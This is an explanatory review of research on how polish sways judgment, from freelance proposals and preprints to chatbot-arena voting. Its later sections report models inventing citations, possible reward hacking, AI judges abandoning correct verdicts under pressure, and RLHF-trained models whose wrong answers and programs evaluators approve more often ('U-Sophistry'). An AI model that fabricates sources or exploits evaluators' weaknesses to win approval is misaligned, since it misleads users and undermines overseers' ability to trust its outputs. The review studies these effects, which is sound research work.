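### The same papers before and after editing

Professional readers respond to polish too. For *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the researchers checked that the technical content stayed the same. Thirty economists with PhDs then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that any had been edited. They spent a median of 4.5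 minutes on each paper.

| Economists' judgment | Effect of editing |
|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | +0.20 standard deviations |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | +8.4 percentage points, from 59% |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it | +4.1 points, from 33% |
| Chance of rejecting it without review, as a journal editor | −5.1 points, from 48% (not significant) |

The effect on conference acceptance is large for six hours' work by people with no training in economics. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal in which being a former colleague of the editor gave an author a 3.7-percentage-point higher chance of having a paper sent to reviewers.

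The gains seemed larger for papers that were badly written to begin with. Editing raised their chance of conference acceptance by 11 points, compared with 6 points for the better-written half. But with only 15 papers in each half, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The effect may not all be bias, even though the economics was identical. A separate panel of writing experts rated the key messages much easier to find in the edited versions, by 0.58 standard deviations. An economist with only four minutes may have missed a good idea in an original version and seen it in the edited one, in which case the higher mark was the more accurate one. The experiment can't separate this explanation from bias, because it had no independent measure of how good each paper was.

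The only comparable experiment had the opposite result. In 1980 Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and academics rated the easier-to-read versions less favourably. Feld and colleagues' study has a stronger design because it used more papers, professional editors and whole papers instead of single sections. They also suggest that attitudes to plain language have changed since then.

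### Why good writing could be a fair signal

A reader might have good reason to trust well-written work even if the writing contributes nothing. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why, using education as his main example. A signal is informative if it is easier for good candidates to send than for poor ones, so that only the good ones find it worth sending.

Suppose winning a freelance programming job is worth $100 to a worker, and a proposal tailored to the job raises the chance of winning it by 5 percentage points. The tailored proposal is then worth $5. A skilled programmer understands the job description quickly and can write the proposal in time worth $3. A weaker programmer takes longer to understand it and needs time worth $8. Only the skilled programmer has a reason to write one, so the employer can infer something about skill from receiving a tailored proposal, even if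 its content contains no evidence of skill. If a language model cuts the cost to ten cents for both programmers, both will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applied this idea to Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. Employers have little time to choose. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that they get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Before ChatGPT appeared, workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each proposal, but employers could apparently still learn something from that effort.

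### What changed on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one addressed the particular job. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The table compares proposals from before ChatGPT's release with those from after late March 2024, by which time the platform had offered its own AI writing tool for almost a year.

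| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a bid as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per standard deviation of tailoring | about 5 points | about 0 |

The last row directly measures cue validity. A five-star result means the worker finished the job and the employer gave it top marks, so it reflects the work and not just the application. Workers who sent tailored proposals did better before ChatGPT but not afterwards, and the later estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

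These figures cover only workers who got the job, which can make a cue look weaker than it is, as can also happen with funded startups. Employers relied less on tailoring in the later period, so this distortion should have been smaller then and is unlikely to explain the fall.

Proposals written with the platform's own tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier figure. Among these, applications that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Time spent still predicted good results about as well as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal.

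Employers' reliance on tailoring began to fall soon after the release of ChatGPT and fell further once the platform introduced its tool. By 2024 tailoring had stopped predicting results at all, but employers still gave it a little over half as much weight as before, measured in dollars. They may have had other reasons to like a tailored proposal, but if not, that remaining weight was misplaced.

A second team, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), studied the same platform over a shorter period in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They looked at five million cover letters from the months around the tool's launch in April 2023, and measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between each letter and the job description. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79%.

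Workers had used the tool for only 17% of the letters. The drop was probably so large because employers couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to distrust every well-tailored letter, including those people had written themselves. The platform's tool may not have caused the whole drop, since workers could also use outside tools and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

Using the tool seems to have helped individual workers at first. Cui and colleagues estimate that it raised the chance of a reply by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%, although the effect was significant only at the 10% level and faded after two months. This is roughly what one would expect if workers benefited from looking unusually diligent, since that advantage would disappear once most of their competitors looked just as diligent.

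### A simulated market without the signal

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They then removed written proposals from the model, leaving employers to choose by price, reputation and a few other visible details. Without the proposals, employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

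In the model, the shift has two causes. First, workers' visible characteristics, such as their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little else to judge them by. Second, abler workers tended to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile. When employers can't see ability, they put more weight on price, which favors weaker workers because they tend to bid lower. Able workers who needed high pay lost the most, winning jobs 24% less often.

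Employers were slightly better off, because paying lower wages more than made up for hiring weaker workers. Wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were about 4% worse off, even counting the writing time they saved.

Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from how much effort workers put into their proposals and how much they bid, assuming that abler workers find the effort easier. The simulation removes the signal entirely, although real employers still gave it some weight in 2024 and could message applicants before choosing. It also leaves out AI's other effects, such as changes in workers' productivity, so it is best read as an estimate of the old signal's value. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool's launch, but they call this finding preliminary, and overall rates could stay the same while different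 people got the jobs.

### Scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar change in science by analysing 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or during peer review. To find those written with AI help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

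They then measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length, and checked whether each paper posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely. The pattern held in all three preprint collections, and when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

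The positive link in ordinary papers is compatible with Oppenheimer's finding, because he kept the content fixed and added needless long words. In ordinary papers, a difficult subject may need long words, and researchers who have mastered it may use more of them.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written prose often disguises weak research. But the more complex AI-written papers scored lower, which suggests that the prose didn't fool reviewers. The reviewers may have recognized weak research despite the prose, or they may have disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot's and marked the papers down whatever their merits. The data can't show which, because publication and review scores both reflect reviewers' judgments, and there is no independent measure of quality like the five-star results on Freelancer.com.

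The researchers acknowledge that their method for detecting AI help almost certainly misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. The papers it finds therefore come disproportionately from authors who left the text mostly unchanged, and who may have been less careful in other ways. The method would count polished AI-assisted papers by careful authors as unassisted. So the results are stronger evidence about unedited AI prose than about AI help in general.

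Once researchers showed signs of using AI, they also posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the collection. Some of this difference may arise because people who are writing more papers have more chances to try a new tool. If AI use caused even part of the increase, reviewers have more to read and less time to check each paper, while polish is becoming a less reliable sign of quality.

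### Help for people writing in a second language

The old signal was never equally fair. An excellent programmer who writes English slowly might have needed $8 worth of time to write the proposal, just as a weak programmer would, and the two would have looked the same. Only 4 of the 22 students in the editing experiment were native English speakers. If the students' papers lost marks for their English rather than their economics, editing corrected an error in the judgments.

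Language models offer the same help for almost nothing. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89% after adopting AI. The increase was 24% to 46% for researchers in English-speaking countries whose names were classed as Caucasian. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the larger increase in the first group is what one would expect if difficulty with English had been limiting their output.

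The best evidence that such help can be harmless is a hiring experiment by Wiles and co-workers, which Cui and colleagues describe. Job seekers who got help from a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar did better at finding work, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. If the mistakes had helped employers spot weaker workers, correcting them should have lowered satisfaction.

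These findings are compatible with the collapse on Freelancer.com, because the two kinds of help affect different cues. Galdin and Silbert separated their scores into parts and found that, before ChatGPT, employers valued evidence that a worker had read and understood the job description. General features, such as clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills, had no significant effect. Correcting a worker's grammar leaves that evidence intact, but a tool that reads the job description and writes the proposal supplies the evidence for a worker who may never have read the description.

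In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill and colleagues argue that AI can make differences in skill between applicants either harder or easier to see. They become harder to see when weak writers gain the most from AI, as happened on Freelancer.com, where the best writers' letters improved 27% less than the weakest writers' did. They could become easier to see where skilled people gain more. Cui and colleagues report that in Cowgill and colleagues' own experiment with job applications and startup pitches, AI made employers and investors worse at telling candidates apart.

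### What readers rely on instead

Employers on Freelancer.com turned partly to workers' past reviews. The correlation between review scores and replies rose by 5% after the AI tool appeared, much less than the 51% fall for tailoring. Reviews are harder to fake than cover letters, but newcomers don't have any. Kusumegi and colleagues fear a similar shift in science, with editors paying more attention to an author's reputation and university. The researchers who gained most from help with their English could then be at a disadvantage again because of where they work.

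Recruiters may also look harder for signs that a person wrote a letter. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they came to value good human-written letters more. This preference rewards effort only if recruiters can recognise such letters. Employers on Freelancer.com could not know who had used the tool, and workers who can make an AI draft sound personal would benefit too.

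Effort may still show in other ways. Most workers on the platform sent the AI's draft with little or no change, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on editing. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them. But if the editing itself helped, employers were noticing something in those letters that the tool could not yet produce on its own.

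## Votes on chatbot answers: assertiveness, length and citations

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena (2026), the company that now runs the site, reports collecting more than five million votes, which it uses to rank the models. Most voters can't easily check an answer about tax law or a medicine, so they are judging partial work. They tend to prefer answers that are longer, more cheerful and contain more citations. In one experiment, annotators missed more errors in answers written in a confident tone.

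### How votes become scores

The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each chatbot gets a score β, and the chance that a voter prefers chatbot A to chatbot B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Two chatbots with equal scores each win half the time, and a chatbot whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time. The site chooses the scores that make the actual votes as likely as possible. Reward models use the same formula but score each answer instead of each chatbot.

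A chatbot can earn a high score with accurate answers or with attractive ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that launched the site, tries to separate the two by adding style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z starts as

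(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that only the relative difference counts. Answers of 500 and 520 words differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled z so that it could compare different features.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while those for the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases were between 0.019 and 0.031. If length differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers.

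Adjusting for style lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the rankings at the time, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted ranking still doesn't measure accuracy. LMSYS points out that an answer may be longer because it shows its reasoning, which may also make it better. In that case, the adjustment removes credit the chatbot deserved. It also doesn't correct for aspects of style that nobody has measured, such as tone.

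Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added tone and emojis to the formula, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These raw win rates may partly reflect which chatbots tend to write in a cheerful tone, but a positive tone still helped after the adjustment.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the chatbots that fell in the adjusted ranking. The site complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025), and changed its policies as a result. We can't tell from the adjustment what Meta changed, but the episode shows that developers have a reason to tailor chatbots to voters' preferences.

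### Assertive answers and missed errors

A vote doesn't show whether the voter noticed any errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) therefore compared the errors people marked with those found in a careful check.

The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they told a model to sound either authoritative and knowledgeable or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions called for simple or complex language. Paid annotators marked errors in 1,500 answers, and a separate group rated the answers' overall quality. The researchers themselves then checked a sample of 300 examples for each type of error.

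The annotators missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the careful check found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The careful check found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, but the annotators' error counts did not vary significantly with complexity. The annotators were therefore misled by one cue and made little use of another that could have helped them. The researchers acknowledge that the careful check was not strictly unbiased, because they did it themselves.

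Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they sounded. For example, one model was told to sound unsure and was asked for a sloe gin recipe. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, then described how to make ordinary gin. Anyone who wanted the recipe would rightly give that answer a low rating. Across all the models, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, although Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their comparison of errors.

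The cautious answers also expressed doubt in the vague way that Gaertig and Simmons found people dislike. A chatbot that gave probabilities instead might lose less approval than these results suggest.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues tested which errors lower an overall rating. One group of annotators marked errors in 900 answers, and another rated the answers' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. Some raters may have cared little about such errors, but others probably didn't notice them.

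Annotators also found it hard to judge accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different request. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though they had been told to ignore the request when judging the facts.

### Length and citations in search answers

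Some chatbots search the web and cite what they find, which gives voters another cue. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on such chatbots over seven weeks in 2025 and used the same method as style control to analyze them. The last column of the table shows how often an answer with one standard deviation more of a given feature would beat an answer from an equally strong chatbot.

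| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

These are all correlations. A longer answer may win because it covers more of the question, and a chatbot that has found more sources may have got more information from them. The coefficient for length was only 0.156 when voters wanted to look up a simple fact, so their preference for longer answers seems to depend on what they need.

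*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that length itself makes people more trusting. When people in its experiments judged how likely a model's answer was to be right, longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Voters may reasonably prefer a longer answer for its detail, but that doesn't explain why people would think it more likely to be correct.

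Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two problems. The calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and people think every answer is 85% likely to be right. Telling them the 70% figure would fix their average confidence, but they still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and that changing the explanations to convey uncertainty can help.

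The last two rows of the table are less certain than the first two. To check whether the citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. This was expensive, so they did it for only about 800 conversations. Each coefficient therefore has a margin of error of at least about 0.14, and the sample could be too small to detect a moderate preference for supporting citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, but voters could still penalize them.

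Still, irrelevant citations were associated with winning, and a voter who followed the links would have little reason to reward them. Some would be hard to spot even after opening the source, because the claim differed only subtly from it, but others were only loosely related to the topic. The simplest explanation is that many voters see that a claim has a source and don't open it.

Answers that linked to technology sites, community blogs or social media got slightly more votes, and answers that linked to Wikipedia got slightly fewer. After looking at losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. If so, voters paid some attention to whether a source suited their question, even if they didn't check what it said.

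### Made-up citations

If people reward citations without opening them, training on their judgments might teach a model to invent citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in twelve versions of openly available models. Three were base models, trained only to continue text. The other nine had also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The model usually learns first by imitating example answers, then from rewards or preferences.

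Each model answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The questions were split equally among well-known sources, real but obscure ones, and sources that did not exist. Naboulsi asked each question in several ways and looked for invented citations using databases and an AI judge with web search.

The post-trained models invented at least one citation in 34% of answers to questions that didn't mention citations, and in 74% of answers to questions that requested at least two. Requesting a long answer without mentioning sources raised the share to only 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The number of citations explains another part, since an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. Adjusting for that number made the effect of requesting citations much smaller but did not remove it.

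In the base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%. These models often ignored the request and cited nothing, so the lower share doesn't mean they were more careful. Naboulsi later added three models, including a base model that invented far more citations when asked for them. With these models included, the rise in post-trained models remained, but the fall in base models almost disappeared.

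Reward hacking could explain these results, but so could the simpler fact that post-trained models follow instructions. A model asked for two sources may invent them if it can't recall two real ones, even if it was never rewarded for inventing sources.

Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction before collecting the data. If training rewards answers for looking well sourced, invented citations should increase most on questions about obscure sources, where a real citation exists but is hard to recall. On those questions, the rate rose from about 5% in base models to 57% after the last stage of training, but this increase was not significantly larger than the one for famous sources. With the three extra models, the increase was slightly larger for famous sources.

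The timing also counts against rewards as the main cause. The odds of an invented citation were about ten times higher after the imitation stage than in the base models, and about seventeen times higher after the later stages. Most of the increase therefore happened before anyone trained the models on preferences.

Naboulsi also built a simple automatic judge that scored answers only on how many citations they had and how plausible those citations looked, not on whether they existed. It preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs, but this preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. Such a judge would therefore reward a model for citing more, but not for making its fake citations more convincing. No people took part in that test, so the votes in *Search Arena* are better evidence of what people reward.

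Naboulsi asks whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking and answers "possibly, but not proven". Settling this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a hand check of 150 citations, the automatic verdict was right about 72% of the time. Naboulsi then had the weakest part of the checking redone. The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots.

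### Checking two million claims

None of these studies shows how often the chatbots that voters prefer are accurate. Arena addressed this question in an audit published in July 2026. It took a random sample of votes, extracted the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web, and estimated the probability that each was true. The sample contained over 2 million claims, from about 130,000 votes in the general Text Arena and 40,000 in Search Arena.

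AI agents with web search, not people, checked the 2 million claims. Arena adjusted the agents' probabilities using a separate set of claims it had already verified, but the results still depend on how well the agents search and how reliable their sources are.

The agents judged 87% of the claims in Text Arena and 89% in Search Arena to be true. Answers averaged about 5 checkable claims in Text Arena and nearly 10 in Search Arena. If errors were independent, an answer with 5 claims would be entirely correct about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and one with 10 claims about 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31). Errors probably cluster in particular answers, which would leave more answers entirely correct. Even so, a voter who assumes that a well-presented answer has no mistakes will often be wrong.

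Across chatbots, voters' preference had a weak positive correlation with accuracy. Arena then recalculated the scores, giving accuracy more and more weight, and most of the top chatbots did worse.

That loss can occur even if voters don't prefer inaccurate chatbots, because the leaders on any measure tend to do less well on another measure that is only weakly related to it. If the correlation were 0.2, a chatbot 2 standard deviations above average in preference would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in accuracy, so giving accuracy more weight would usually lower its score. The audit shows that votes are a poor guide to accuracy, which is less alarming than if voters rewarded errors.

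The correlation is also between chatbots' overall scores, whereas a voter compares two answers to one question. Voters might often pick the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is large, even if the overall scores are only weakly related. Arena's published findings don't include how often this happens.

Accuracy is also only part of an answer's quality. The audit compares the average truth of the claims in two answers, so an answer with one true claim beats one with nine true claims and one false one. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an answer whose claims are mostly true. A chatbot judged only on accuracy could therefore do well by saying very little. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic" and explains that the optional new ranking gives accuracy only 25% weight, partly for this reason.

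### How firmly people hold their choices

A voter who barely prefers one answer may be easily swayed by its length or tone. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of their choices, using a method psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some votes, they saw their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to explain why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page showed the *other* answer, presented as the one they had selected.

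People failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four. But the swap came after the vote, on a page that showed only one answer, so this result doesn't mean the original votes were wrong or random. Some people may also have noticed the swap and assumed it was a harmless glitch. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

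The written explanations are more informative. In 18 of the 200, people said the answer was not theirs. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and hadn't read the new page closely. Another 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to classify. People clearly defended the swapped answer in only 42 (21%). One participant had chosen a correct explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a muddled answer that described Lucifer as a planet.

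Many of the choices were probably close. The pairs came from a public set of answers that annotators had already compared, and Wu's participants agreed with those annotators only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Wu also tested how unreliable votes affect a reward model by reversing some of the votes used to train it. With 30% reversed, the smaller of two reward models became only 4.5 percentage points worse at predicting people's choices, but the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Unreliable votes may therefore make a reward model depend more on length, and a developer who checks only its accuracy could miss the change.

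### AI judges

Developers often replace human voters with language models, which are cheaper and faster but have many of the same biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, cites earlier findings that these models favour longer answers, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both them and people. It also lists a tendency to trust claims attributed to authorities. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to assess deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias towards answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

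*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured bias towards style at between 0.10 and 0.76 before any correction, depending on the judge, and found that bias towards length differed between model families. A correction that works for one company's model may therefore not work for another's. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of how well models behave.

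AI judges kept better track of their choices than people did, but they gave in more easily under pressure. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, usually with their original reasoning still in view. But when Wu described their choice correctly and then said the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

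AI judges may also favour their own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those same answers. But some research may exaggerate this bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify a flaw in the usual method: a model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and could then choose its own for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. They estimate that correcting this flaw could reduce measurement error by about 90%.

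## The 2024 experiment: models trained on approval and evaluators short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on human approval. People judged outputs from before and after the training. They approved the outputs more often after training, although correctness had barely changed, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result.

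Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry. The U stands for "unintended" by the developers, who wanted correct answers and got more convincing ones. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to mislead anyone or contains any information that its answer is wrong.

### Three rewards

The study separates three scores that the same output can receive:

- **True correctness** is what the developers want. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do for every output during training.
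- **Human approval** is the verdict of one person with limited time, who may miss subtle errors or trust an assertive tone.
- **The training reward** is an automatic imitation of human approval, such as a reward model's score. It is cheap enough to use throughout training.

The hypothesis is that the reward model picks up people's weaknesses, such as a liking for rhetoric, and the policy (the model being trained) learns to exploit them. People would then approve more of the policy's outputs, whether or not they are correct.

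The last step could fail because the policy trains against the automatic reward and never interacts with the evaluators, so it might learn tricks that work only on the reward. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that developers trained on an automatic score called ROUGE. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could see the problem and reject them. U-Sophistry is harder to notice because the output also convinces people, including developers who read a few examples to check on progress.

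Most earlier studies of misleading models induced the behaviour on purpose. In one, researchers told a model to deceive people, and in another they trained a model on vulnerable code. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the behaviour would appear without being induced, so they aimed to use ordinary prompts, training examples and rewards.

### Reading questions and programming problems

The researchers chose two tasks for which they could look up the right answer.

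| | Reading questions (QuALITY) | Programming problems (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's job | Pick one of two answers about a long passage and argue for it | Write a Python program |
| Standard for correctness | The answer chosen by three to five people with no time limit | The program passes every official test, 34 on average |
| Starting model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters |
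| Evaluators | 35 freelancers | 10 students |
| Time limit per judgment | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

QuALITY normally offers four answers to each question, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so evaluators could look up a quotation or search for a key scene but not read the whole text.

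Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained each model to imitate examples. The reading model learned from 531 answers with arguments, and the programming model from 2,148 reference programs. The researchers then trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from 8,525 earlier human judgments of answers and arguments about passages like those in the reading task, and the general one from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.

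Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people evaluated programs. The evaluators mostly wrote unit tests, which are sample inputs with a known correct output. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest official tests, counting a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs could pass it.

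This rule imitated the evaluators quite well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators judging the same program. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts, so their approval was a better indicator of whether a program passed two easy tests than of whether it worked. The programming experiment is RLHF only in a loose sense, because the reward came from a rule that researchers wrote, not from people's ratings.

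### The evaluators and their pay

The freelancers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programmers studied computer science or electronic engineering and knew Python well. Wen and colleagues started with 45 freelancers and 20 programmers. After a practice round of ten judgments each, they dropped freelancers who were very inaccurate, especially those who agreed with every argument. They also dropped programmers who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts. Ordinary raters might well do worse than those who remained.

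For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions. Training had changed whether the model was right on 50 of them. The other 200 were balanced between questions the model got right both before and after training and questions it got wrong both times. The researchers then weighted the judgments so that the overall rates would represent a typical set of questions. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

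Evaluators gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. For the reading task, a correct judgment earned $3 and any other $1.50. The programming task had a more elaborate scale:

| Programmer's verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
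| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues designed this scale to discourage people from answering "unsure", and warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities. The payoffs support that warning. If p is the chance that a verdict is right, claiming certainty earns 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars on average, and claiming 75% earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Certainty therefore pays better whenever p is above one in six. Even an evaluator with only a 50% chance of being right would expect $5 for claiming certainty, but only $2 for answering "unsure". This may have led evaluators to approve some programs they would otherwise have marked "unsure". But the pay was the same for both versions of the model, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

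### More approval without more correctness

The table shows what changed after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Correctness | Little change | −1.8 points | Little change |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

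The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. The abstract by Wen and colleagues reports rises of 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by about 60% in both cases.

A developer who looked only at approval would see a better model in all three settings. But the figures show where the extra approvals came from. Evaluators can make two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. The error rate is the sum of the two, and approval minus correctness is the difference between them. So the change in wrong outputs approved, as a share of all outputs, is

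(change in error rate + change in approval − change in correctness) / 2.

For the general reward, wrong answers account for (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval, or nearly all of it. If correctness did not change at all in programming, nearly all of the rise in approval there also consisted of wrong answers.

The task-specific reward had a different effect. Again assuming that correctness was unchanged, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and also rejected about 5 more right ones. Their error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Part of this may come from counting "unsure" as a rejection, which records a mistake whenever an evaluator can't decide about a right answer.

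Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the comparison could be unfair, because training might change which questions the model gets wrong, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. The reading task had only two possible answers, so a model that was wrong both times picked the same wrong answer both times. Evaluators were then judging two arguments for the same conclusion, and any difference in approval must come from the arguments or from chance. This doesn't hold for the programming task, because two wrong programs can fail in different ways.

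The restriction also makes the false positive rates less precise. Because the sample was balanced, each rate probably rests on about 100 questions, which would give each rise a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The same starting model had a rate of 41.0% in one reading comparison and 46.7% in the other, which gives some idea of how much these figures depend on the choice of questions. The rises are too large to be explained by this imprecision, but their exact size is uncertain.

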